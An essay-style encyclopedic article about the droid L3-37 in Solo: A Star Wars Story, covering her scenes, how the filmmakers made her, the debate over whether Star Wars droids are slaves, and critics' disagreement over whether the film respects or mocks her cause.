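# L3-37 in Solo: A Star Wars Story and the question of droid rights

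## Who is L3-37, and what does she do in the film?

L3-37 is a robot in *Solo: A Star Wars Story*, a 2018 film in the space adventure series that George Lucas began with *Star Wars* in 1977. She co-pilots a cargo ship, the Millennium Falcon, and believes that robots deserve the same rights as the people around them. The British writer and actor Phoebe Waller-Bridge plays her. Her supporting role ends well before the film does, but viewers have argued over it since the release. They disagree about whether the robots of Star Wars are slaves, whether the film takes L3-37's cause seriously, and what the other characters do with her mind once her body has failed.

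*Solo* tells the early life of Han Solo, the smuggler Harrison Ford played in *Star Wars* (1977). Lawrence Kasdan, who had written for the series since *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), wrote the script with his son Jonathan. Phil Lord and Christopher Miller began directing in January 2017. Lucasfilm, the company that makes Star Wars, dismissed them that June because they believed they were making a comedy, while Lucasfilm had wanted only a comic touch. Ron Howard replaced them and reportedly reshot around 70% of the film. It opened in the United States on May 25, 2018 and took about $393 million worldwide on a budget of nearly $300 million, making it the first Star Wars film to fail at the box office.

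Only part of the plot concerns L3-37. Han and Chewbacca, a tall, furry alien called a Wookiee, join a thief named Tobias Beckett, and the gang loses a shipment of starship fuel that it owed to a crime boss. To clear the debt, Han proposes stealing raw fuel from the mines of the planet Kessel. Raw fuel is unstable, so the gang needs a very fast ship. Qi'ra, Han's former sweetheart, who now works for the crime boss, knows where to find one. The ship belongs to the gambler and smuggler Lando Calrissian (Donald Glover), and L3-37 flies it with him.

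### Droids and how their owners control them

"Droid", short for "android", is the Star Wars word for any robot, from talking humanoids to machines that only beep. Astromech droids, such as the squat R2-D2, repair ships and help navigate them. Protocol droids, such as the human-shaped C-3PO, translate and advise on etiquette. Most droids in the films have owners, who can control them with restraining bolts and memory wipes.

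A restraining bolt is a small cylinder that an owner attaches to a droid. According to *Restraining Bolt*, an entry on the official Star Wars site, it limits the droid to behaviours the owner wants. It works with a handheld "caller", which compels the droid to stop what it is doing and report to its master.

Unlike a restraining bolt, which controls a droid's actions, a memory wipe erases its memories and perhaps its personality. Background material for the series says that most droids start with only enough processing ability for their assigned work but can develop a personality as they gain experience. Regular wipes prevent this. C-3PO's memory is wiped between the prequel films and the 1977 original, which The Playlist's *What Makes L3-37 The Secret Weapon Of ‘Solo’* notes with some dismay.

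### A droid who built herself

L3-37 wears no restraining bolt when the film introduces her, and in the wider fiction she has never had a memory wipe. She also doesn't match any standard model. In Entertainment Weekly's *Phoebe Waller-Bridge's Solo character is a self-made droid with moxie* (2018), Jonathan Kasdan described her as "sort of a mutt" because she had improved on her original design with parts from several kinds of droid. Her head looks a little like the dome of an early BB unit, the same type of droid as the ball-shaped BB-8 in the later films, and her chest and shoulders are partly based on R2-D2. At a press event that Monsters and Critics covered, Waller-Bridge explained that L3-37 had used astromech and protocol droids to make herself taller, stronger and more independent, then added, "It's like, where did you get those bits?"

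L3-37's name is a joke about "leet", an internet spelling style that replaces letters with numerals. In leet, 3 stands for E and 7 for T, so L337 reads as LEET.

The film does not tell the audience that L3-37 built herself. The Playlist called this a remarkable thing to learn from a press conference, since the film does not even imply it. The story comes from the tie-in books. In *Solo: A Star Wars Story: Expanded Edition*, Mur Lafferty's 2018 novelization, L3-37 tells it to Qi'ra in a speech that Wookieepedia's *L3-37* reproduces. Her first owner cleaned her sensors, forgot to put the restraining bolt back on and went to bed, leaving her alone in a workshop full of spare parts. She gave herself a two-legged body, enlarged her memory to hold intergalactic maps and learned every known ship. She then downloaded all the droid freedom cases on record in any government's courts. In this account,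 her skill as a navigator and her politics both began when her owner forgot the bolt.

The books are less consistent about her principles. In *Lando's Luck*, another tie-in novel, she considers it barbaric to salvage parts from other droids, which is an odd view given her history. She does consistently object to restraining bolts. When Lando jokes about fitting her with one, she refuses to fly for a week and strands them both on the desert planet Tatooine.

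### Her scenes

L3-37 first appears in a lodge on the snowy planet Vandor, where Han is playing cards against Lando to win the Falcon. Customers there also watch droids fight each other in a pit. L3-37 is trying to reason with one of the fighters. She also berates the spectators, telling them that droids are sentient and have rights, according to the official *L3-37 Biography Gallery*. From the beginning, she bases her claim to droid rights on sentience, the capacity to feel and be aware.

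Ralakili, who runs the pit, argues back, and she grabs him by the face. (Clint Howard, the director's brother, plays him, and Waller-Bridge recalled him asking her to hit him harder.) Lando, who has agreed to take the gang to Kessel, tells her to "Let go of the mean man's face," according to the dialogue on MovieQuotesandMore's *Solo* page. She grumbles that the lodge does not even serve "our kind", and goes with him. The Playlist credits her with breaking up the fights, but that seems overstated, since she makes a scene and then leaves when Lando, her captain, tells her to.

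L3-37 is annoyed that Lando has not consulted her about the Kessel job. Han offers to take her place if she would rather not fly, but Lando insists that she is going. She asks whether this is because he is her "organic overlord" ("organic" means a living creature rather than a droid), and he answers that it is because he is her captain. He tells Han that he would have her memory wiped, except that "she's got the best damn navigational database in the galaxy". He raises his voice to add that she could use a fresh coat of paint, and she warns him not to press that button with her.

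The two of them bicker like this throughout, and the exchange passes quickly, but it is the film's clearest statement of L3-37's status. Lando talks about wiping his co-pilot's memory as something he could arrange. He says he doesn't do it because her data is valuable, and mentions neither any objection from her nor any affection for her. He says this to Han, and raises his voice only for the insult about the paint. The line also matters to the plot, because Han remembers the database later, when he needs it.

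The Falcon is impounded when the crew reaches it. *L3-37 Biography Gallery* calls the device holding the ship down an "ion restraining bolt". Beckett removes it in exchange for a reduction in Lando's share of the profits.

During the flight, L3-37 orders Han out of the co-pilot's seat, which is hers, and talks privately with Qi'ra about Lando's supposed feelings for her. Her best-known line also comes in this part of the film, when Lando asks, "You need anything?" and she replies, "Equal rights?" His question is a small courtesy anyone might offer a colleague, but she answers as though he meant it. Waller-Bridge improvised the reply, as Jonathan Kasdan confirmed at the press event.

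The Pyke Syndicate, a criminal organisation, relies on forced labour on Kessel. It keeps shackled slaves, some of them Wookiees, in the mines and staffs the control room above ground largely with droids. According to the official entry *Kessel Control Center*, the director, Quay Tolsite, uses droids to save money and controls them with restraining bolts. Qi'ra gets the crew inside by pretending that Han and Chewbacca are slaves she wants to trade. While those two go after the fuel, Beckett and L3-37 overpower the guards in the control room, and L3-37 starts working at a computer terminal to help the others reach the vault.

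She also pulls the bolt off one of the droids there. *DD-BD*, on the official site, identifies him as an administrative droid who once worked on a pirate ship. The Empire impounded the ship, and the syndicate bought him at auction for a fraction of his worth. L3-37 tells him, "Congratulations, you're liberated," and "Scoot," then adds, "Free your brothers or sisters or something. Just give me some space."

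DD-BD does as she suggests. According to the official site's illustrated synopsis of *Solo*, he frees the other droids in the room one at a time, and one of them presses a button that unlocks the shackles of every slave in the mines below. The prisoners rise against their guards during the robbery.

L3-37 goes to Kessel to navigate, on a job she has not chosen, and not to start a revolution. She frees one droid, and her words suggest that she is partly trying to get rid of him. The other droids do the rest, including freeing the living prisoners. L3-37 embraces the revolt only once it is under way. When Lando asks what she has done, she tells him that she has found her true purpose and is glad they took the job. By the time the fighting reaches the landing area, she is shouting "Rebellion!"

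Gunfire hits L3-37 as the crew boards the Falcon. Lando carries her upper body onto the ship, where her systems fail. With Imperial fighters in pursuit and a dangerous region of space ahead, the others connect her neural core to the Falcon's navigation computer, and Han uses her data to escape.

### How the filmmakers made her

Waller-Bridge wore a physical droid suit on set, although press reports describe her work as motion capture, the technique in which a computer-generated figure copies an actor's recorded movements. She explained in an interview for Rural Mom's *SOLO* (2018) that the production scanned her body, made a complete replica of it and built the suit around the replica so that it would fit exactly. The droid's legs, arms, chest plate and head were attached to a skin-tight green leotard. Effects artists later erased the parts of her that still showed and put wires and machinery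 in the gaps. She could move all her joints, and she said this was the first droid suit to allow proper movement. She connected this to the character, who had made herself more flexible, faster and stronger than any droid she was likely to meet.

Waller-Bridge stressed L3-37's politics, calling her fearless, uncensored and "a revolutionary", with an agenda "bigger than the sum of her parts". She said it was great to play "a droid with a message". Waller-Bridge was already known for *Fleabag*, the television comedy she wrote and starred in. Howard said she had helped bring L3-37 to life in funny and surprising ways.

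The filmmakers deliberately made the droid female. "We thought it was more than time for that," Jonathan Kasdan told Entertainment Weekly, which billed L3-37 as the first female robot with a major role in a Star Wars film. He said that he and his father had based her on women in their lives who made their will known, and that she was "subservient to no one". That phrase describes her manner accurately but her position less well, since her captain can speak of having her memory wiped and can overrule her about where she flies.

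Kasdan traced the idea for L3-37 to a remark by Christopher Miller about the 1977 film, in production notes that he posted on Twitter and Flickering Myth quoted. Miller found it funny that a bartender in the Mos Eisley spaceport refuses to have C-3PO in his bar, because droids seem to be the best-behaved customers in the galaxy. TheWrap's *‘Solo’ Writer Reveals Four Scenes Conceived by Phil Lord & Chris Miller* lists the droid companion among the dismissed directors' ideas that survived into Howard's version. L3-37's complaint that the lodge does not serve "our kind" reverses the bartender's line by giving it to a droid.

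According to Wookieepedia's summary of the book *The Art of Solo*, in early versions of the story L3-37 came with the Falcon when Lando acquired it and had built the ship's navigation computer into her own body. In the finished film, her navigation system is instead installed in the ship.

A collectible art book included with the Blu-ray edition sold at the American retailer Target in the autumn of 2018 made a different claim about her origin. It describes L3-37 as "the first mechanical being in Star Wars to embody" an idea that George Lucas "devised in the early 2000s: droid rights, activism, and autonomy". A fan pointed out the passage on Twitter that October. Based on the passage, Wookieepedia's *Droid rights* reports that the concept originated with Lucas.

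The wording supports a narrower claim about L3-37 herself, that Lucas had the idea first and she was the first character to embody it. It doesn't say that the Kasdans, Lord or Miller learned of the idea from him, and it names no script or character that he had in mind. At the time given, Lucas was making the second and third prequel films, neither of which has a droid like her. Kasdan's account and the art book's are compatible, since Lucas could have thought of droid activism and left it unused, and Miller could have come to it separately, through a bartender Lucas had written decades earlier. How seriously Lucas took the idea is harder to judge, since he also said in 2004 and 2005 that droids have no soul.

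## Are the droids of Star Wars slaves?

Some argue that droids are slaves because they feel, remember and make choices, yet the people around them buy and sell them, control their movements and erase their memories. On this view, owning such a being is slavery, whatever it is made of. Pop Culture Detective's 2020 video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* defines slavery as one intelligent being owning another and having total control over it. Colleen Etman's *The Droids You're Looking For* (2021), an article in the *Popular Culture Studies Journal*, tests the argument on the films from 1977 to 2019 and the television series *The Mandalorian*.

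Few people dispute that droids are property, since they are sold and have their memories wiped on screen. Most of the disagreement is about what droids are and what follows if only some of them can feel.

### What droids feel and decide

The films never explain how a droid's mind works, so viewers have to judge by behaviour. C-3PO frets, sulks and takes offence in almost every scene. R2-D2 speaks only in beeps, but he can scheme. In the 1977 film, he tricks Luke Skywalker into taking off his restraining bolt, then runs away to finish a mission that Princess Leia gave him. Nautilus' *The Intelligent Life of Droids* compares this with child development, noting that children generally cannot manipulate other people in this way until they are at least three or four.

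The evidence for pain comes mainly from *Return of the Jedi* (1983), in which R2-D2 and C-3PO report to a droid overseer in the palace of the gangster Jabba the Hutt. One droid screams as a machine pulls it apart, and another as hot irons burn its feet. Matt Brown discussed the scene in a December 2015 *Destroy All Monsters* column for ScreenAnarchy and concluded that droids either feel pain or run programs that make them act as though they do, "if there's even a difference between those two things". There surely is a difference, since a toy can cry without being hurt. But the scene does suggest that droids feel pain, because the overseer seems to use it to keep the other droids in line, which would make little sense if they felt nothing.

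The Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?* also credits droids with an elementary religion, because C-3PO refers to a supreme being. This evidence is weak, since C-3PO may just mean Anakin Skywalker, who built him and whom he greets as "the maker" in *Attack of the Clones* (2002).

Droids develop their personalities through experience, and Pop Culture Detective infers that they acquire sentience in the same way. On this view, not every droid on screen is conscious, but every droid could become so, and owners who order regular memory wipes are preventing it. According to Wookieepedia, which draws on a tie-in book to *Solo*, the droid rights movement within the fiction asks why owners are advised to wipe their droids' memories to remove personality quirks if droids have no personalities. C-3PO's quirks are hard to dismiss as mere faults, like a clock running slow, though an owner could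 answer the movement that way.

### Sold, given away and rewritten

Luke owns the two droids because his uncle, the farmer Owen Lars, bought them. Jawas, small scavengers on the planet Tatooine, shoot R2-D2 with an energy weapon, fit him with a restraining bolt and line him up with other captured droids in front of Owen, who needs labour. Etman calls this a slave auction rather than a hiring fair. C-3PO talks up his own skills to Owen, but the Jawas get the money. Owen first picks a different astromech droid, which would separate R2-D2 from C-3PO, and takes R2-D2 only because the first one is defective. This reminds Etman of real auctions where slaveholders split up families.

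Luke is a kind owner. He cleans and repairs the droids and tells C-3PO not to call him "sir". But when R2-D2 runs away, C-3PO hides for fear of punishment, and Luke uses the restraining bolt to force him out. The bartender in Mos Eisley then refuses to let either droid into his cantina, and they wait outside. Etman compares the bartender's rule with the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South after slavery ended.

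In *Return of the Jedi* (1983), Luke gives both droids to Jabba as part of a plan to rescue Han Solo. R2-D2 has a role in the plan, but nobody has told C-3PO about it, so he believes Luke has really given him away and protests that Luke "never expressed any unhappiness with my work". According to Wookieepedia's *Droid*, a reference book states that the Rebel Alliance, Luke's side in the war, treats droids as sentient beings and not as property. Yet Luke could hardly have given away a human comrade without telling them.

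At the end of *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), Bail Organa, a senator whom the film presents as kind and heroic, hands the droids to a ship's captain and orders him to wipe C-3PO's mind. C-3PO objects, and R2-D2 seems to laugh. The wipe explains why C-3PO shows no memory in the 1977 film of Anakin, who built him in the prequels. Brown notes this but still finds it appalling that Organa treats the wipe like restoring an iPhone. Etman thinks it could count as something close to murder, because C-3PO's body survives without the sum of his experiences. She also observes that he has the same anxious personality afterwards, which weakens the comparison. Severe amnesia may be a closer comparison, though inflicting that on someone would also be a grave wrong.

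Reprogramming is more drastic than wiping, since it changes what a droid wants. In *Rogue One* (2016), the rebel spy Cassian Andor has captured and reprogrammed K-2SO, an Imperial security droid, who becomes a loyal member of the team and dies protecting it. In *The Mandalorian* (2019), IG-11 arrives to kill a child and, after reprogramming, becomes the child's nurse. Etman objects that neither droid consented. She argues that the audience approves because good people did the reprogramming and gained an ally, and that no hero wonders whether it was right.

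Kuiil, a character in *The Mandalorian*, offers a defence, holding that droids are "neutral reflections of those who imprint them". If so, IG-11 had no self for anyone to violate. This is difficult to accept because IG-11 later overrides his own programming to sacrifice himself for the others, as Pop Culture Detective points out. Just before he does so, he denies that he is alive in any meaningful sense. Etman calls his change from killer to nurse "a pure flip of a switch", but that description fits his death less easily.

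Star Wars also has people whom everyone calls slaves. In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), the junk dealer Watto owns the young Anakin and his mother, Shmi. Both have a transmitter in their bodies that will explode if they try to escape. Etman compares the device with the restraining bolt, though a bolt does not kill. She notes that Anakin and Shmi have a home, food and possessions of their own, more than any droid in the film has. Anakin resents being called a slave but sees nothing wrong with building C-3PO to help his mother. The Jedi knight Qui-Gon Jinn tells Shmi that he did not come to free slaves, a line that *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By* (2013) calls one of the most frightening in the prequels. The heroes show little urgency about ending any kind of slavery, but the only slaves they keep themselves are droids.

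### What *Solo* added to the argument

Etman thinks that most of the films avoid the question and that *Solo* finally addresses it. She treats L3-37's protest at the fighting pit as a real argument. L3-37 tells one of the fighters that the spectators are using it for entertainment, that it has been "neurowashed", and that it should "Exercise some free will!" Etman thinks this equates a droid's programming with brainwashing. The owner retorts that his droid "never had it so good", which reminds Etman of the excuses people once made for slavery. She also considers the revolt on Kessel important because droids and shackled living prisoners free themselves together, and the film treats them as equals.

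Etman overstates L3-37's freedom by calling her fully autonomous and taking the jibe "organic overlord" as a sign that Lando has no actual control over her. Lando can still overrule her, and although she behaves as a free person would, nobody in the film has acknowledged that she is one.

Some critics prefer to call droids servants, but Etman rejects the word because servants receive wages. The freedom to leave is arguably a better test than pay, and droids lack that too. R2-D2, for example, has to trick Luke before he can leave.

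Dan Hassler-Forest reached much the same conclusion in The Washington Post's *‘Solo’ gets one thing right* (2018), published six days after the film opened. In the passages that Etman quotes, he argues that by stating explicitly that droids are conscious, the film challenges an "innocent" picture of slavery that viewers had accepted for decades. He suggests that they accepted it because the heroes treat droids with affection and "the droids never complain". The claim about complaining isn't quite right, since C-3PO complains constantly. "We seem to be made to suffer," he says early in the 1977 film. "It's our lot in life." Unlike L3-37, though, he never suggests that anyone should change it.

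Hassler-Forest also writes that people had largely ignored the master-servant relationship until *Solo*. That may be true of fans, but critics had already written about it. The philosopher Robert Arp proposed "droid liberation" in 2005, and Brown made the full case more than two years before the film.

L3-37 shouts "We! Are! Sentient!" at a crowd that ignores her. This explicit statement comes from a character, and audiences can think her mistaken, but it carries weight because it agrees with how droids had behaved on screen for forty years.

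### Slavery without its racial history

Writers used robots to stand for slaves long before Star Wars. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 Czech play in which artificial workers overthrow their human masters, and derives from a term for forced labour. Isaac Asimov later devised his three laws of robotics, which require fictional robots to protect and obey people, largely in reaction to stories of revolt. In a video essay, Pop Culture Detective quotes the literary scholar Isiah Lavender III, who observes that laws meant to keep humans safe also keep robots in bondage. Asimov wrote in 1981 that intelligent robots could be "friends as well as servants", which Pop Culture Detective considers a fair summary of how Star Wars presents its droids.

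Its main criticism is that the films depict slavery and segregation without addressing race. The auction and the bar that refuses to serve "their kind" resemble scenes from American history, in which white people enslaved Black people and later segregated them, but in the films the victims are machines. According to the essay, the films' writers want slavery for "gritty, seedy texture" and do not want to deal with the history they are drawing on. The essay argues that slavery "used in this de-racialized way" becomes a fantasy that audiences can enjoy in comfort, whether or not the writers intend it.

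A defender could reply that slavery is much older than the American kind, and that Lucas did not model the droids on slaves. He based R2-D2 and C-3PO on two bickering peasants in Akira Kurosawa's *The Hidden Fortress* (1958). Brown explains that the peasants' low position reflects the class system of feudal Japan. Aristotle's definition of a slave as a living tool, which one of Etman's sources applies to Anakin, also contains nothing about race. This reply is more convincing for the droids' general position than for the cantina, where the resemblance to segregation is specific.

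In a later short story by Chuck Wendig, the bartender hates droids because of the Clone Wars, the conflict in the prequels in which one side fielded an army of them. Etman points out that this is unfair to C-3PO and R2-D2, since living commanders controlled those droids and the war ended about two decades earlier. The explanation also removes the scene's connection to American history, because what looked like American racism now has an unrelated cause in the plot of Star Wars.

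Pop Culture Detective thinks the allegory can work, and praises Janelle Monáe's albums *Metropolis* and *The ArchAndroid* for using androids to make powerful political points. The essay also warns against stories in which a liberation movement turns out to want supremacy instead of freedom. L3-37 comes close to this in the official guide to *Solo*. In Wookieepedia's summary of the guide, she longs for droids to "overthrow organic rule", though in the film she asks only for equality.

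### Souls, programs and battle droids

George Lucas is the most authoritative source against the argument. According to Wookieepedia, he denied that droids have souls in a featurette on the 2004 DVD set of the original trilogy and in a *Rolling Stone* interview of June 2005. He reportedly said that some droids, such as R2-D2 and C-3PO, are very human in nature but are only programmed to act like human beings. In 1977 he had told *Rolling Stone* that "Obviously droids are servants of man", but also that they were his "favorite people" and that he wanted to get into "their problems in life".

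Wookieepedia concludes that Lucas did not intend droids to be sentient, but his reported words do not go that far. Whether something has a soul is a religious question, separate from whether it can suffer. Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid* notes that Christian theology reserves the soul for humans, while some of the Eastern religions that influenced Lucas grant souls even to inanimate objects. Many people who deny that a dog has a soul would still object to burning its feet. Later Star Wars writers have not followed Lucas. In a 2022 comic, some characters regard a droid's neural core, the part of L3-37 that the crew connects to the Falcon, as its soul.

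Lucas's claim that droids are only programmed is stronger, because a program could in principle produce C-3PO's complaints without any distress behind them. But the same doubt would apply to every droid in every scene, and Lucas directed the scenes in which R2-D2 is shot to make audiences worry about him, even though, by Lucas's account, there is nothing to worry about.

Obi-Wan Kenobi, one of the wisest characters in the series, seems to agree with Lucas. In *Attack of the Clones*, he says, "If droids could think, there'd be none of us here." In *The Life of Droids*, Gibbons, Denton and Yu (2025) counter with a line from the same film, in which C-3PO says R2-D2 does "an excessive amount of thinking" for a mechanic. They also note that Obi-Wan is joking with a cook who has identified a weapon that the Jedi's analysis droids could not, and who has just teased him about the difference between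 knowledge and wisdom. They add that the belief is convenient for a man whose friends rely on R2-D2 to risk himself for them.

The battle droids are a more serious difficulty. In the prequels, the heroes cut down thousands of them, and Nautilus observes that viewers respond with joy or even humour. Etman describes the whole army as having one bumbling personality. In a factory scene in *Attack of the Clones*, machinery puts C-3PO's head on a battle droid's body, and he finds himself firing at Jedi and shouting "Die, Jedi dogs!" before he recovers and apologises. The scene is a joke, but it suggests that part of what a droid wants may come from the body its head is attached to.

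Etman and Pop Culture Detective both explain the armies of battle droids by noting that a family film can show battlefield slaughter if the dead are machines. This tells us why the writers made the droids disposable, but it does not prove that they feel nothing, and Nautilus acknowledges that they sometimes show worry and fear. To reconcile the two kinds of droid, Gizmodo suggests that the films may show most droids as flat because they take the owners' point of view. The suggestion is clever, but it could explain away any evidence that a droid lacks a mind.

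The argument does not need to cover every machine in the galaxy. If C-3PO and R2-D2 can feel and choose, the heroes own at least two slaves. Etman allows that small cleaning droids may be closer to robot vacuum cleaners, although one of them flees from Chewbacca in apparent terror.

### Could someone have programmed L3-37 to want freedom?

L3-37 demands freedom, but a sceptic can deny that the wish is her own. Hypable's *Do droids deserve emancipation?* (2018) raises the possibility that Lando wanted a droid with an attitude and gave her this personality. It also points out that she frees other droids but never really resists her own role, and considers whether loyalty or her programming holds her back.

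Hypable replies by asking whether a droid that can be programmed to want freedom is entitled to it. The article argues that once L3-37 understands what it would be to live without human commands, keeping her under them is oppression. This moves too quickly from understanding to entitlement. A recording can demand freedom, but nobody owes it any. If L3-37 really has the wish, however, its origin does not seem to matter much. People get many of their deepest wishes from their upbringing, and nobody thinks a prisoner's desire to leave is worthless because the prisoner's parents taught it. The objection that her wish was programmed therefore adds nothing to the earlier doubt about whether droids have feelings at all.

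If programming discredits L3-37's wish to be free, it equally discredits C-3PO's willingness to serve, so owners cannot cite contented droids as proof that they do no wrong. Hypable compares those droids with the house-elves in J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books, whose masters say that elves are slaves by nature. L3-37 makes a similar point when she tells the fighting droid not to "blindly follow the program".

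In the tie-in account, L3-37 built herself, so Lando could not have designed her opinions. Hypable instead cites the rebellion on Kessel, which it believes "spoke for itself". That is weaker evidence, since the droids there began freeing one another at L3-37's suggestion. The prisoners' release is a better example because she had not suggested it.

### Droids after *Solo*

In *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), C-3PO has translated a message that his programming forbids him to speak. The pilot Poe Dameron proposes a procedure that would extract the message but erase C-3PO's memory. C-3PO is horrified, but Rey, the heroine, leaves the decision to him, and he agrees for the sake of his friends. Etman sees real progress in this scene because someone finally asks for his consent. Pop Culture Detective is less impressed because the film uses his farewell to make more jokes at his expense.

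*Andor*, a television series about the spy who reprogrammed K-2SO, goes further with B2EMO, an old droid who belongs to Cassian's household. When Cassian's adoptive mother dies, B2EMO grieves, and the neighbours speak to him with respect. Nobody suggests erasing his memory or switching him off. Inverse's *Star Wars canon is fixing the most bigoted thing about the classic films* calls him a citizen of his planet and credits L3-37 for this, reasoning that people would have heard about the Kessel revolt five years earlier. The article's only evidence for that link is the dates. The scenes show that people in Star Wars can treat a droid as family, which makes it harder to excuse Luke and Organa on the grounds that they knew no better.

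The droid rights cause has stayed small. Wookieepedia lists the 2025 novel *The Mask of Fear* as only mentioning it.

Gibbons and colleagues, writing in December 2025, argue that audiences accept the mistreatment of droids because the films make it funny. They count the bolting, dismemberment and torture of droids among the most repeated scenes in Star Wars, and argue that the films play each one as a "pantomime" so that viewers don't feel bad. They compare both the filmmakers and the droids' makers with Victor Frankenstein, who gave life to a creature and then failed to care for it. Their main example is Anakin, who switches C-3PO on to say goodbye, leaves him without his outer covering, and promises to make sure that his mother doesn't sell him. C-3PO, who hadn't known that he could be sold, replies "Sell me?" in alarm.

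Gibbons and colleagues recognise that the comparison with Frankenstein is limited, because his creature takes revenge while C-3PO still wishes his maker well. They write that droids do not seek to rescue themselves from their condition. That is true of C-3PO, but not of L3-37 or the droids on Kessel.

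## Does the film respect her cause or mock it?

Gibbons and colleagues complain that Star Wars makes the mistreatment of droids funny, but L3-37 herself makes many of the jokes in her scenes. Critics disagree about whether audiences laugh with her or at her. Some think the film uses her to make fun of feminists and other activists.

### The welcome in May 2018

Many early reviewers liked L3-37 better than the film. In The Atlantic, Spencer Kornhaber called her "a robot revolutionary" and the series' "first woke bot", using slang for alert to injustice. He conceded that this might make her sound like a gimmick, but found "fascinating implications" in her for Star Wars and for popular culture. Nerdist named her the best new character.

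The Playlist considered L3-37 the most fully formed robot in the series because earlier droids have personalities but remain subservient. It added that she could have left Lando at any time, since she had been strong-minded enough to build herself. But her strength of mind doesn't show that Lando would have let her go. In *There's A Feminist Droid In 'Solo' & You're Gonna Be Totally Obsessed*, a preview for Bustle, Olivia Truffaut-Wong went further and wrote that L3-37 has "no maker and no master" and does not take orders. In the finished film, she takes one in her first scene, when Lando tells her to let go of the pit owner's face.

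The roboticist Robin Murphy, who reviews films on the site Robotics Through Science Fiction, thought *Solo* got little right about robots except that one can have a female voice without being a "sexbot". This delighted her, though she noticed a "slight undercurrent of objectification". She thought it was probably the first film to play a robot uprising for laughs. She compared L3-37 to the American women's suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony and the anti-alcohol campaigner Carrie Nation, and wrote that the suffragette angle "is meant to be funny". The mine on Kessel, where robots supervise while living people do the hard labour, sobered her. It reminded her of the middle-management jobs that artificial intelligence was removing.

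Murphy enjoyed the joke and recommended the character. Other critics saw the same joke and disliked it.

### The case that she is a punchline

The most detailed attack on the early praise is *L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade*, a 2019 Los Angeles Review of Books blog essay. It argues that critics mistook an explicit treatment of droid rights for a serious one. On this view, L3-37's slogans are like a selfie in a T-shirt that says "FEMINIST", because they tell the audience nothing about the rights or the conditions that make anyone demand them. Her lines are all punchlines, and Lando, her closest friend, mocks her more than once. When she says "Equal rights?", he pauses, rolls his eyes and walks away.

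Lando says he would have L3's memory wiped if she weren't such a good navigator. The essayist also sees in this remark an old joke about a man who would get rid of a nagging woman if she weren't useful to him. Reviewers made matters worse by calling her "feisty" and praising her "sass", words that the essayist thinks people use to make women's rage seem sweet and manageable. This part of the argument is convincing, but it applies more to the reviewers than to the film. Nerdist, for example, called her "sassy" and "salty" and meant it only as praise.

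The essay's strongest evidence comes from Kessel, where L3-37 mutters "Barbaric" as she removes DD-BD's restraining bolt, then jokes that he is liberated. The essayist finds this hard to square with the droid who screamed herself hoarse at the fighting pit. DD-BD beeps in confusion, and the essayist takes the joke to be that freed slaves wouldn't know what to do with themselves. In the mine below, Chewbacca sees other Wookiees in chains and abandons the mission to fight for them, and the film treats his choice seriously. L3-37's uprising, by comparison, is "a lark" that distracts the guards while her friends commit a robbery.

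The difference in tone is real, but the plot does not support everything the essayist concludes from it. DD-BD does work out almost at once what to do with his freedom, and one of the droids he releases unlocks the prisoners' shackles, so the serious liberation in the mine depends partly on the comic one upstairs. L3-37 does not set out to change anything on Kessel, as the essayist says, but she keeps encouraging the revolt after it has stopped being useful to the robbery.

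The essayist also describes the early praise as nearly unanimous, which it wasn't. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw, who reviewed the film for The Daily Dot, had expected to love L3-37. She enjoyed Waller-Bridge's performance but found the dialogue "frustratingly one-note", since almost every line was an angry comment about droid rights, often played for laughs. She thought *Rogue One* had written K-2SO with more nuance. She considered L3-37 a wasted opportunity because a droid activist should have suited Star Wars, which is about people finding ways to survive an oppressive regime.

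Mediaversity Reviews, which grades films on their treatment of gender, race and sexuality, also thought that *Solo* largely treats her as a joke even though she raises uncomfortable points. /Film's *The Women Of 'Solo: A Star Wars Story' Deserved Better* complains that her anger never seems justified and that nobody, including Qi'ra, takes her seriously. The writer felt at times that the script agreed with internet trolls who sneer at "SJWs", or social justice warriors, and called the character "a jab at feminism and activism instead of a commentary on it".

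Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist media critic, likewise said that L3-37 mocks feminism. Sonny Bunch, a conservative critic, also saw a parody of activists, but he enjoyed it. Since critics with opposite politics recognised the same parody, those who took offence probably did not imagine it. The critics' agreement does not show that anyone intended the parody, or rule out another reading of the scenes.

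### Lando, Qi'ra and the question of sex

L3-37's private talk with Qi'ra on the flight to Kessel matters to the dispute over whether the film respects her, though it has nothing to do with droid rights. AceShowbiz (2018) quotes her as saying, "I'm sure you noticed that Lando has feelings for me." She isn't sure she returns them. When the conversation turns to whether a human and a droid could be together physically, she tells Qi'ra that it works, and Qi'ra can barely keep from laughing.

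The Los Angeles Review of Books essayist waited for the film to make viewers regret sharing Qi'ra's amusement. That moment seemed to come when Lando holds the dying L3-37, but he "sheds a tear or two and moves on". The essayist concluded that L3-37's conversation with Qi'ra was only a joke about a robot who thought she deserved love and had imagined the whole relationship. *Solo: A Shortcoming of Gender and Sexuality*, a post on the blog Coherent Cats, gives the opposite interpretation, that Lando proves her right by risking his life to reach her and cradling her body. His behaviour is at least evidence that she did not imagine his attachment. Pop Culture Detective describes his grief as sincere and out of character, and criticises the film for cutting it short so that Han can fly the Falcon for the first time.

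A /Film article expressed unease about L3-37's "desire for sex", given her belief that humans enslave droids, but the desire she describes in the film is mainly Lando's. Lando's remark about the memory wipe is a better reason for unease, because a romance in which one partner could have the other's mind erased is troubling whichever of them is in love. Nothing in the film suggests that the filmmakers noticed this problem.

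The same conversation led critics to disagree about whether the film passes the Bechdel test, which asks whether two women talk to each other about something other than a man. The Los Angeles Review of Books essayist thought *Solo* barely passed. Mediaversity Reviews said it failed because L3-37 is a "femme-presenting droid" and not a woman. The conversation is about Lando, so it could not earn the film a pass even if L3-37 counted as a woman.

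The argument widened shortly before the release, when an interviewer asked the screenwriters whether Lando was pansexual and Jonathan Kasdan replied, "I would say yes." Good Morning America quoted the head of GLAAD, an LGBTQ media organisation, who defined pansexuality as the capacity to be attracted to people of all genders, or regardless of gender. Kasdan also said that he would have loved to include a more explicitly LGBT character, and spoke of a "spectrum of sexuality" that "droids are a part of".

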